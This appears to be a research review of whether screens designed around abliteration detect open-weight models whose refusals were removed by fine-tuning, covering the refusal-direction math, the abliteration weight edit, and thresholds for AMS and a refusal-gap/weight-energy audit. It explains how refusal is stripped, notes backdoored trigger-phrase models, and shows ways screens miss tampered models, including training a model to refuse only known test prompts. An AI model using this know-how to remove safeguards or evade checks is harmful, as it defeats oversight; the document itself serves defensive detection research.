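# Whether screens built on abliteration can detect models uncensored by fine-tuning

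## How refusal is removed from open-weight models

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into text. Before release, most developers train their chat models to decline requests for things like malware or poisons, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter them, and one popular alteration removes the refusals. People share the altered models on model hubs such as Hugging Face, which host saved sets of weights called checkpoints. Several researchers have built screens to check the internals of these models for signs that somebody has removed their refusals. The screens draw heavily on research into one removal method, called abliteration, and it is much less clear how well they detect models that lost their refusals some other way.

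Two modified copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-weight chat model, show that a screen can catch one uncensored model and miss another. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, ran both copies through AMS, a screen developed at Google Cloud, and gave each 20 harmful requests. AMS flagged an abliterated copy, which complied with 93 per cent of the requests, but passed a copy called DarkIdol, which complied with 97 per cent. DarkIdol's AMS score was 5.45, close to the 5.67 of Meta's original and well above the abliterated copy's 3.33.

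This evidence is thin, because the sample was only twenty requests and a simple program judged the responses by looking for refusal phrases in their first 250 characters. By the same test, Meta's unmodified model already complied with 57 per cent. Less is also known about how DarkIdol was made than about the abliterated copy. The abliterated copy's Hugging Face card, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, names the method and credits the code to the developer FailSpy. In *Request*, a post on the same site, DarkIdol's maker, aifeifei798, mentions a readjusted "module combination" but names no training method. That phrase could equally describe a merge of several existing models or a training run. Messenger classes DarkIdol as an uncensored fine-tune, a model that further training has made compliant, but adds that nobody has publicly documented the exact procedure.

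### Refusal as a trained behaviour

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives rather than holding a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a large Llama base model that was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with loosely related dates and facts. Later training produces orderly answers to questions, as well as most refusals.

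Developers teach refusal by collecting unsafe prompts, pairing each with a refusal or a safer reply, and training the model on the pairs. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that this procedure blocks over 95 per cent of unsafe prompts on two benchmarks but commonly causes false refusal, where the model also turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on just 256 safety examples complied with 2 to 6 per cent of the requests in two harmful sets, depending on how the examples worded the refusal. However, the same models answered only 39 to 71 per cent of the safe questions in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording.

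A few hundred fine-tuning examples teach a model how to respond to a request for an explosive, but they add little to what it knows about explosives and leave most of its existing knowledge unchanged. The model therefore tends to still work after its refusal is removed.

### The refusal direction

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its own output to it. The running list is called the residual stream, and its contents at a particular layer and token are the model's activations there. These activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can test whether harmful requests produce activations in a different part of that space from harmless ones.

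They do, and the difference has a simple form. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector that points from "harmless" to "harmful", and dividing that vector by its own length gives the refusal direction r:

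d = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

r = d / ‖d‖

Here μ is the mean activation of a group at one layer and one token position. The calculation yields one candidate for each combination of layer and token position in the short template that follows the user's request. The researchers tested the candidates on another set of prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

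Erasing a direction r means subtracting from each activation x its component along r, which gives x − r rᵀx. The term rᵀx is a single number, the amount of r in x. In two dimensions, if r points along the horizontal axis, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, drawn from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the intervention they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. When the researchers instead added the vector to the activations for 100 harmless instructions, the models began refusing those. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two results show that the direction affects whether a model refuses.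 A direction that merely accompanied refusal might also have shown up in the averages, but removing or adding it would not have changed the models' behaviour in this way.

Some of the 13 models had learned to refuse from example responses and others from comparisons between responses, so the result did not depend on one style of safety training.

Refusal may not depend on a single direction. *RefusalGuard* (2026), drawing on later geometric work, treats refusal as a low-dimensional structure in the residual stream, a "cone" containing many directions that can each affect refusal. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews the findings since 2024 and calls the evidence mixed. Some groups suppressed refusal better by removing several directions at once. Others found that distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect when used to steer a model, or that one dominant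 direction governed refusal while smaller ones modulated it. The 2024 result still shows what a single direction can do, but it does not establish that refusal has no other support in the model. A screen that monitors only one direction could miss any such support.

### Abliteration

Erasing r while the model runs requires special code that intervenes at each step. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent edit to the weights has the same effect. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, traces the name abliteration to a 2024 blog post by Maxime Labonne that popularised this edit. The published formula applies to each matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream:

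W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For any input a, the original matrix adds Wa to the residual stream, and the component of Wa along r is rᵀWa. After the edit, that component becomes rᵀWa − (rᵀr)(rᵀWa), which is zero because r has length one and so rᵀr = 1. The edited matrix therefore adds nothing along r, while the part of Wa at right angles to r is unchanged.

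Under this formula, the old and new matrices differ by r multiplied by a single row of numbers, rᵀW. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, and it is about as simple as a change to a matrix can be. The method requires no training and no examples of harmful answers.

How well abliteration works varies by model. On 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, Arditi and colleagues recorded a success rate of 79.2 per cent for the edited Qwen 7B. The edited Llama-2 7B reached 79.9 per cent without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, but 22.6 per cent with Meta's default one. The edited Llama-2 could evidently still refuse, at least when prompted to.

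Some later tools change how the edit removes the direction, to limit damage to the model's other abilities, and others remove several directions. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which Young counts as a form of abliteration, optimises each weight matrix without using a direction, so that its outputs for harmful prompts resemble its outputs for harmless ones. Young compared older and newer releases from the same developers in five pairs, using 972 harmful prompts and an automatic judge. After direction-based edits, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. Abliteration therefore covers different edits with different effects, and a checkpoint labelled abliterated may still refuse a fair number of harmful prompts.

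### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Further training can also remove refusal. It specifies the desired behaviour and lets optimisation determine how the weights change, whereas abliteration specifies the weight change that produces the behaviour.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. For each token in an example response, it adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives that token. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(next token | prompt, response so far), summed over the response. Lambert describes this as a per-token update that makes the model better at predicting the next token in texts like its training data. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the same loss for safety training, where the example responses are refusals. When the example responses comply instead, the same procedure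 makes refusal less likely. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability that a response opened with one of 22 refusal phrases from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07 across five models.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss for a pair is −log logistic(β·k), where k is how much more the model prefers the better response than its frozen copy does, β is a constant, and the logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so k is zero and each pair has half its maximum influence on the weights. That influence fades as k grows. *When Autoregressive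 Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* describes safety training in which the refusal is the better response and the harmful answer the worse one. Training that uncensors a model reverses this preference. Unlike SFT, DPO works on whole responses and includes an example of what to avoid.

Neither loss contains r or any activation. Both depend only on the model's output probabilities, and many different weight settings can produce nearly the same probabilities. A model trained to comply might therefore lose its refusal direction, or it might keep the direction but no longer use it. The formulas don't determine which happens, so finding out requires examining the trained model.

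### Screens and what they are for

A screen tests a candidate checkpoint's activations or weights for signs that refusal has been removed. Some screens need only the candidate, while others compare it with a reference checkpoint, the trusted original it supposedly descends from.

The obvious users of such screens are model hubs, which host other people's uploads, and companies that build products on models they did not train. For hubs, Hurtado frames the problem as determining, before deployment, whether a particular set of weights has had its refusal mechanism stripped. For companies, Messenger lists several ways to end up with the wrong weights. An attacker might swap the files in a registry or during a download, an insider might edit them, or a developer might pick up a modified version by mistake. The file name does not protect against any of these.

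People also test models by asking them harmful questions, and they should. But Messenger points out that this testing is slow, covers only the harms that somebody thought to include, and can be cheated by training a modified model to refuse the well-known test prompts and comply with everything else. AMS takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a data-centre graphics processor, while a run of HarmBench takes an estimated 30 to 60 minutes. Messenger still recommends prompting any model that passes AMS, so the screen saves time on the clear cases and adds a second kind of evidence on the rest.

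Meta's Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduces, is a separate model that classifies prompts and responses. Meta found that it cut policy violations by 65 per cent on average, and it can be a useful part of a product. However, it does not evaluate a checkpoint, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

A screen's recall is the share of models without refusal that it flags. Each one it misses, as AMS missed DarkIdol, is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless modifications that the screen flags. Hurtado tested a screen on 57 uncensored checkpoints and 37 benign ones. At a threshold chosen on those same checkpoints, it caught 53 of the 57, a recall of 93 per cent, and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37, a false positive rate of 14 per cent.

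The 93 per cent recall was measured on 57 models that Hurtado describes as public abliterations. A hub that relied on this figure would be assuming that it also holds for checkpoints uncensored by SFT or DPO. The signal follows from abliteration and may not appear when fine-tuning produces the same behaviour.

A screen built on abliteration could plausibly also detect models uncensored by fine-tuning. If refusal depends on one direction, any way of ending refusal has to interfere with that direction somewhere, and a measurement taken there should register the change. But fine-tuning could interfere later in the network than the screen measures, or could leave the direction in place and break only its link to the output. Testing this requires checkpoints with a known original, a measured compliance rate and a documented training method. DarkIdol gives good reason to ask the question, but its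 training method is undocumented, so it is a poor test case.

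## What the screens measure and why abliteration triggers them

Messenger's AMS and Hurtado's two-signal audit each take two measurements of a checkpoint. AMS calculates a separation score and a direction similarity from the checkpoint's activations. The audit calculates a refusal gap, also from activations, and a weight energy, which compares the checkpoint's weights with the original model's. Standard abliteration tends to shift all four measurements, but for different reasons, some of which have little to do with refusal.

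### The separation score

The separation score, σ, measures how far apart a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie. AMS runs 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful mean to get a direction. It then projects each activation onto that direction, which reduces every prompt to a single number. The score is

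σ = (m₊ − m₋) / s

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean projections for harmful and harmless prompts, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the two groups. If the harmful prompts average 10, the harmless ones average 2 and s is 2, then σ is 4.

AMS does this for layers between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network and keeps the layer with the highest σ. It then repeats this with two more sets of 16 pairs. One set contrasts ordinary instructions with attempts to override a model's instructions, and the other contrasts acceptable requests with ones a model should refuse. The lowest of the three scores decides the result. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0. The test needs only the candidate model, which it runs once on each of 96 prompts (96 forward passes).

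Abliteration removes any difference between harmful and harmless prompts that lies along the refusal direction r. However, AMS calculates a new direction for every candidate, so it can still detect differences along other directions. Abliteration will therefore usually lower σ, but not necessarily below 3.5. AMS's warning about the abliterated copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came entirely from the harmful-content set of 16 prompt pairs, where σ was 3.33. On the refusal prompts, σ fell from 7.87 to 5.96, which still passes easily, and on the instruction-override prompts it rose from 3.78 to 4.32.

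A high σ does not show that a model refuses anything. Messenger's results include the base version of Gemma-2-9b, Google's nine-billion-weight model, before it was trained as a chat assistant. Its lowest score was 5.29, a clear pass, and it scored higher on the harmful-content prompts than the chat version, which scored 4.66. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.69 on the same prompts. Some models evidently learn to distinguish harmful from harmless text before they are trained to refuse, and a model that later lost its refusals could still make that distinction.

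The thresholds also come from a small sample. Messenger set them using the same models the paper evaluates, and placed the pass line at 3.5 so that abliterated models, at about 3.3, would get a warning. To test how much σ depended on the choice of prompts, Messenger redrew the 16 pairs at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated σ each time. The 95 per cent intervals had a median width of 3.36, more than twice the distance between the critical and pass lines. The interval for the abliterated Llama copy ran from 1.82 to 5.27, which covers all three categories.

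### Direction similarity

AMS's second test compares the candidate's direction with one stored from a trusted original. Both directions have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To pass, a candidate needs a cosine above 0.8 and a σ within 20 per cent of the original's. A company can store this baseline, which takes up about 50 kilobytes per model, instead of the original weights.

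A cutoff of 0.8 leaves some room for noise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction from each of 100 draws of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. These directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the overall direction, and no cosine was below 0.90. AMS uses half as many prompts, which probably makes its directions noisier. But it runs the same prompts on both models, which matters because the paper also found an average cosine of only 0.70 between directions from its training prompts and one from a separate "gold" set.

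Geometry shows why abliteration should fail this test. Let u be the original model's direction at some layer, and let c be the cosine between u and the direction r that abliteration erases. If the edit erases r and changes nothing else, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks to √(1 − c²) of its former length, and the cosine between the remaining difference and u is also √(1 − c²). With c at 0.9, both values are about 0.44. The remaining difference's cosine with u would stay above 0.8 only if c were below 0.6, which would mean that the erased direction differed noticeably from the one AMS measures.

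The abliterated Llama copy roughly follows this pattern. Its cosine with the original averaged 0.45 across layers and fell as low as 0.30. At the layer AMS selected, the cosine was 0.55 and σ had dropped by 41 per cent, so the model failed both checks.

An abliterated copy of Gemma-2-9b's chat version behaved differently, with an average cosine of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.70. Gemma 2 has a normalisation step between each matrix and the residual stream, which rescales the matrix's output. A matrix whose output has no component along r can therefore still add one after rescaling. The copy's creator reported that the standard edit did not work as expected and used a different procedure. The average cosine and the change in σ of about 15 per cent are both within AMS's limits, but Messenger counts the copy as a failure because the cosine is below 0.8 at other layers.

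### The refusal gap

Hurtado's refusal gap, ρ, also uses a direction from the original model, but doesn't require a new one for the candidate. It measures how much of the original model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts remains in the candidate along the original direction.

Hurtado calculates a refusal direction r_ℓ for every layer ℓ in the middle third of the reference model, using 500 pairs of prompts. The harmful prompts come from three public benchmarks. For each one, Hurtado wrote a harmless prompt on a similar topic that starts with the same verb, so that the difference would reflect refusal rather than subject matter or wording. The formulas are:

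gap(M) = average over the middle layers of r_ℓᵀ(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

As before, μ is a mean activation, here at the last token of the prompt. An unchanged model has a ρ of 1, and the screen flags any model with a ρ below 0.5.

The edit that Arditi and colleagues describe also changes the embedding matrix, which supplies the residual stream's initial contents, so the stream afterwards has no component along r. The harmful and harmless means therefore have no component along r, and neither does their difference. If r were also the direction Hurtado measured, ρ would be exactly 0.

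In practice the two directions differ slightly, because abliteration usually removes one direction, chosen from a single layer and token position, while Hurtado measures a separate direction at each layer. If c is now the cosine between r and r_ℓ, the share of the gap that remains at a layer is 1 − c², again assuming that nothing else changes. That share is 0.19 when c is 0.9, and it is below the flag line whenever c is above about 0.71. Hurtado measured ρ between 0.04 and 0.24 on abliterated models from two families, which the formula gives for c between 0.98 and 0.87. Abliteration also shrinks activations overall, which could lower ρ by itself, but when Hurtado rescaled every activation to the same length, ρ rose only slightly, to between 0.07 and 0.32.

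For other modifications, ρ at a given layer is the relative length of the new difference multiplied by its cosine with the original direction. If a modification rotates the difference without changing its length, ρ equals the cosine. A model with a cosine of 0.84, the average for the abliterated Gemma copy, would pass. A model with a cosine of 0.30, the lowest value for the Llama copy, would be well below the flag line. If the modification also halved the length, ρ for the first model would fall to 0.42.

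Fine-tuning doesn't have to rotate or shorten the difference. A layer's activations depend only on the weights up to that layer. If training alters only the layers after the middle third, the activations that Hurtado measures don't change, so ρ is exactly 1 even if the model now answers every harmful request.

### Weight energy

Weight energy, E1, uses no prompts and no refusal direction. It measures how concentrated the change in a model's weights is. For each matrix, Hurtado subtracts the candidate's weights from the reference's to get ΔW, then applies singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The sizes of the pieces are the singular values s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, from largest to smallest. The formula is

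E1 = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The denominator equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, so E1 is the share of the total squared change that lies in the largest piece. Hurtado averages E1 over two matrices in each middle layer, the final matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which write each block's output to the residual stream. A 32-layer model has 24 such matrices. An average of 0.5 or more counts as a flag.

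If the singular values are 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, their squares are 9, 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 16, so E1 is 9/16, or about 0.56. This change has five separate pieces, but its E1 still exceeds the threshold because one piece is much larger than the rest.

Standard abliteration changes each matrix by r(rᵀW), which has rank one. ΔW therefore has a single non-zero singular value, and E1 is exactly 1, apart from rounding error in the saved weights. This is true whatever r represents, so erasing a random direction would also give 1. Removing only half of the component along r halves ΔW but leaves E1 unchanged. Using a different direction for each layer also leaves E1 at 1, because Hurtado calculates it separately for each matrix.

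Removing several directions from the same matrix can lower E1. With k directions, ΔW has at most k pieces and E1 lies between 1/k and 1. Two equal pieces give an E1 of 0.5, which is the threshold, and three give 0.33. Hurtado reports that the changes in public models made this way were still concentrated enough for E1 to flag them when ρ did not.

Fine-tuning doesn't limit the number of pieces in this way. When a training step uses a single token, the update to a matrix is also one column multiplied by one row. The row is the matrix's input for that token, and the column describes how its output should change to reduce the loss. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if plain gradient descent keeps training a matrix on the same input, the total change still has rank one. But a real fine-tuning run uses thousands of tokens with different inputs, so it adds together many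 rank-one updates. Their sum can have as many pieces as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer.

E1 could therefore be close to 1 after training on a narrow set of examples that all push the weights the same way, or close to 0 after training on varied ones. One popular technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small add-on that limits the change to a chosen number of pieces. With 16 pieces, E1 can still be as low as 1/16, or about 0.06. The mathematics therefore puts little constraint on E1 for a fine-tuned model, whereas it determines E1 in advance for a standard abliterated one.

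### WeightWatch, the method behind E1

Hurtado adapted E1 from WeightWatch, a method developed by Zhong and Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon University. They designed WeightWatch to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs and flag inputs that activate behaviour introduced by the fine-tuning, not to decide whether a checkpoint has lost its refusals.

WeightWatch begins with the same decomposition of the same two types of matrix. It takes the output directions of the 20 largest pieces from each matrix, giving 40 directions per layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the highest and lowest cosine between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any later input that produces a value outside the recorded range.

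Zhong and Raghunathan tested this mainly on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger phrase appears in the prompt. They used nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight, WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered responses and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent of triggered responses. The researchers attributed the lower rate to trigger words that were common in ordinary conversations, but the rate rose only to 70 per cent when they repeated the experiment with rarer words.

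They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic or withhold harmful content. WeightWatch flagged 91 per cent of responses to questions about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95 per cent of the relevant responses from a model trained to block harmful content. It flagged only 36 per cent for a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

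WeightWatch gets its directions from whatever differs most between a model's weights before and after a change, so it assumes no particular way of making that change. The makers of its test models had used LoRA, training of all the weights, reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback, and methods that directly alter a model's internal representations. WeightWatch would apply to an abliterated model in the same way. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method needs the base model's weights and would not withstand an adversary who knew how it worked.

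Like WeightWatch, E1 compares weights, but it uses only the relative size of the largest piece of each matrix, whereas WeightWatch uses the directions of 20 pieces. In one backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan found that the direction of the twelfth-largest piece of a matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. E1 would count that piece only in the denominator, which would slightly lower the score. The results for WeightWatch are therefore little evidence of how well E1 detects fine-tuned models.

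### Why edits that add refusal also raise E1

If an edit removes refusal by subtracting a matrix D from the weights, adding D back restores refusal. The two edits are opposites but have the same singular values, because a singular value measures the size of a piece and not its sign. E1 is therefore the same for both.

Hurtado tested this by retraining an abliterated model that refused 12 per cent of harmful requests. The training method came from *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), in which each example response gives a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. These longer, less uniform refusals are meant to make refusal harder to erase, and in the original paper a Llama-2 7B model trained this way still had a refusal score of 92.7 out of 100 after abliteration. Hurtado's retrained model refused every request, but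 its E1 was still 1.0.

If Hurtado used the original model as the reference in this control, ΔW still contained the earlier abliteration, which alone could account for most of the high score. Testing the safety training alone would require applying it to a model that had not been abliterated. The argument about signs holds regardless, but it applies to exact reversals, and ordinary safety training may well produce a less concentrated change.

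Some harmless edits have the same form as abliteration. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) describes how to make a model less likely to refuse innocent questions, such as how to cut off the head of a fish. The researchers find a "false refusal" direction, remove some or all of its overlap with the true refusal direction, and then erase the resulting direction. Writing that change into a model's weights would produce an E1 of 1, although the aim is to leave genuine refusals alone. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) edits a finished model's weights to protect it against abliteration. That edit could also trigger E1 if it were concentrated enough.

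In another check, Hurtado erased a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. E1 was again 1.0, but ρ stayed at about 0.99 and none of the model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. When Hurtado erased the refusal direction itself, ρ fell to about 0 and 75 per cent of responses were unsafe. E1 detected both edits, but only ρ distinguished the one that led to unsafe responses.

Hurtado tried to fix this by counting a concentrated change only when it lay along the refusal direction. It didn't help, because the safety training also changed the weights along that direction.

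### Combining the refusal gap and weight energy

Hurtado instead adds the two measurements together. They are on different scales, so the audit first standardizes each one, subtracting the average for a reference population of checkpoints and dividing by the standard deviation. The combined score is

score = z(−ρ) + z(E1)

where z stands for that standardization. The minus sign means that a smaller refusal gap raises the score.

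In an invented example, ρ averages 0.7 in the population with a standard deviation of 0.3, and E1 averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An abliterated model with a ρ of 0.1 and an E1 of 1.0 would score 2 + 2 = 4. An ordinary fine-tune with a ρ of 1.0 and an E1 of 0.4 would score −1 − 1 = −2. A model with intact refusal and a highly concentrated weight change, with a ρ of 1.0 and an E1 of 1.0, would score −1 + 2 = 1. The audit might or might not flag it, depending on the cutoff.

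Hurtado chooses the cutoff that gives the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate on a set of labelled checkpoints. Unlike AMS's fixed cutoff of 3.5, it would therefore need to be set again for a different population. The combined score separated uncensored models from benign ones better than either measurement alone. This makes sense because the two measurements are only loosely correlated (−0.41) and so often miss different models.

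The audit also takes more computing resources than AMS. It needs the full weights of both models, 1,000 prompts for the refusal gap, and a decomposition of two matrices in each middle layer. Using one computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, Hurtado fully processed 71 of the 273 checkpoints in the registry, although that work also included generating responses to label each model. AMS can check a model with seven or eight billion weights on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

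### How closely each signal depends on abliteration

A signal can depend on abliteration through the direction it measures, the threshold researchers chose, or the models they tested it on. The four signals differ in all three.

| Signal | Direction | Threshold | Uncensored models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation score (σ) | Recalculated for each candidate | Pass above 3.5, set to give abliterated models a warning | 2 abliterated, 3 fine-tuned |
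| Direction similarity | Recalculated, then compared with the original's | Cosine above 0.8 and σ within 20% | The same 5, though not all have published cosines |
| Refusal gap (ρ) | The original's refusal direction | Flag below 0.5 | 57, described as abliterations |
| Weight energy (E1) | None | Flag at 0.5 or above | The same 57 |

The refusal gap is most closely tied to abliteration, because it measures what abliteration removes. A model that stopped refusing by any other route would produce a low ρ only if it disturbed the same direction in the same layers. Direction similarity is a little more general, because it detects any large rotation, including one unrelated to refusal.

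AMS's directions are also less closely tied to refusal than the direction Arditi and colleagues used. They chose theirs for its effect on refusals, while AMS chooses the layer where harmful and harmless prompts are furthest apart, which tests how well the model distinguishes them. σ is linked to abliteration mainly through its pass line, which Messenger set just above the score of one abliterated Llama model.

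Standard abliteration produces the highest possible value of E1, even though E1 has no built-in connection to refusal, so E1 detects this edit very well. Its performance on other models depends on how concentrated their weight changes are.

The test models make the combined score harder to interpret. Hurtado writes in an appendix that the 57 uncensored checkpoints could include uncensored fine-tunes as well as abliterations, but doesn't say how many. The 37 benign checkpoints are 26 ordinary fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models, and none of the 37 had received extra safety training. The cutoff therefore reflects the difference between a group made up mostly of abliterated models and a group of ordinary modifications, and a fine-tune that removed refusal could resemble either one.

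## What supervised fine-tuning does to refusal inside the model

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared abliteration with fine-tuning on Llama-3 8B. The original model had a refusal score of 0.95, meaning that about 95 per cent of its responses to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase. The score fell to 0.01 when they erased the refusal direction and to 0.00 when they fine-tuned the model to comply. Both methods removed almost all refusal phrases from the model's output, but an activation screen can only detect changes inside the model. Researchers have since measured refusal inside models before and after SFT. Some found that the refusal direction moved or shrank considerably, and others found that it hardly changed.

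### Why the loss allows more than one solution

The derivative of the SFT loss with respect to the correct next token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Training therefore pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 when p is 0.01 to 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once the model reproduces the examples, further training changes it very little, regardless of the state of the rest of the network by then.

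A deliberately simple model shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a harmful request produces an amount h along the refusal direction in the middle layers. Later layers multiply h by a factor g to give a push towards refusing, and a separate push b favours answering. The log of the odds of refusing is

m = g·h − b

and the loss for an example that complies is log(1 + eᵐ). With h = 10, g = 1 and b = 4, m is 6, so the model almost always refuses and the loss is about 6.0. Training could reduce h to 3, reduce g to 0.3 or raise b to 11. Each change on its own brings m down to −1 and the loss down to 0.31, and the model now usually answers. If harmless requests have an h of zero, the refusal gap ρ is 0.3 after the first change, which Hurtado's screen would flag. After the other two it is exactly 1.

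Real training probably alters all three, because gradient descent changes every weight that affects the loss. The mix depends on the examples, how long training lasts and which weights it can change. The examples impose few constraints, since ten 200-token responses specify 2,000 tokens, while the model has eight billion weights.

### Two attacks that damage different stages

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *No Two Devils Alike* that different training data lead to different solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, using ten examples each. One set paired harmful instructions with answers. The other gave the model a new identity and taught it to begin its responses by introducing itself. GPT-4 rated the responses to harmful requests on a five-point scale, and both attacks raised the average from close to 1 to about 4.5.

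The researchers then calculated a harmful-minus-harmless direction at every layer of the original model, using the last token of each prompt, and tested how well it separated the two kinds of prompt in the attacked models. In the original model, it separated them well from about layer 14 onwards. The identity attack left this separation almost unchanged. After training on harmful examples, the direction still separated the prompts well from layer 14 to layer 19, but much less well in later layers.

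Leong and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the activations. Training on harmful examples moved them much further for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, whereas the identity attack moved them about equally far for both. They conclude that the identity attack shifts activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't prove this, because shifts of the same length can point in different directions. However, a shift that is the same for every prompt would cancel out of the harmful-minus-harmless difference, which would explain why the activations for harmful and harmless prompts stayed separate.

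In both attacks, the final feed-forward block contributed most to the change in the first word of the response, mainly by raising the scores of words that open an answer, such as "Here" and "To". Attention blocks after layer 23 had a similar effect. In the simple model above, this is an increase in b. Training on harmful examples also suppressed refusal words through the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 23. It lowered the scores of words such as "Sorry" by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9 for the identity attack.

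The damage to refusal extended beyond the first words of a response. When researchers began the attacked models' responses with the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the rate of unsafe text fell by only about half.

Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, so Hurtado's middle third covers roughly layers 11 to 21, and most of those kept their separation under both attacks. AMS would search roughly layers 13 to 26 and keep the one with the highest separation score, so a model could pass with a single intact layer in that range. Based on these results, the separation score should miss both models. The results are less informative about ρ, because a direction can still sort prompts perfectly after the distance between the two groups has halved.

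### Ten harmful examples and a large shift

*RefusalGuard* reports a much larger change in the middle layers. After LoRA fine-tuning on ten synthetic harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 69 to 75 per cent of harmful requests across three test sets. Four other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, complied with 68 to 79 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

To track refusal during training, the researchers took four directions that together span the original model's refusal-related activity. They measured how much of each harmful prompt's activation lay within the space spanned by those directions, on a scale where the original model scores 1.00. The score fell to 0.79 by the 400th checkpoint and 0.68 by the 1,000th, while the rate of successful attacks rose from 7 per cent to 23 and then 41 per cent. When the researchers extracted the four directions again from the trained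 model, the space they spanned had drifted by 0.31, on a scale where 0 means that the two spaces are the same and 1 means that they are at right angles.

The projection fell because a smaller share of each activation was related to refusal, not because the activations shrank overall. The paper also gives the cosine between each activation and its projection, which equals the projection's length divided by the activation's. That cosine fell from 0.91 to 0.63, almost the same proportion as the projection, so the activations must have kept about 98 per cent of their length.

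The run behind these figures seems not to have changed the model's weights. The paper calls it "standard fine-tuning", but its final values match those listed elsewhere for representation fine-tuning (ReFT) at layer 16. ReFT freezes the weights and learns small edits that it applies to the activations as the model runs. The activations would naturally move under this kind of training, because they are the only thing it can alter. The paper plots the same downward trend for LoRA, which does change weights and is closer to what people upload to model hubs, but the ReFT numbers shouldn't be taken to represent ordinary SFT.

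One of the supporting analyses also has inconsistent figures. It measures how evenly activations are spread over the four directions. After training, the largest of the four shares is reported to average 0.53, so the entropy (a measure of evenness) cannot average more than about 1.21, yet the paper gives 1.25. The figures for the original model conflict in the same way. The discrepancies are small and don't affect the paper's other measurements, but they are a reason to want a replication.

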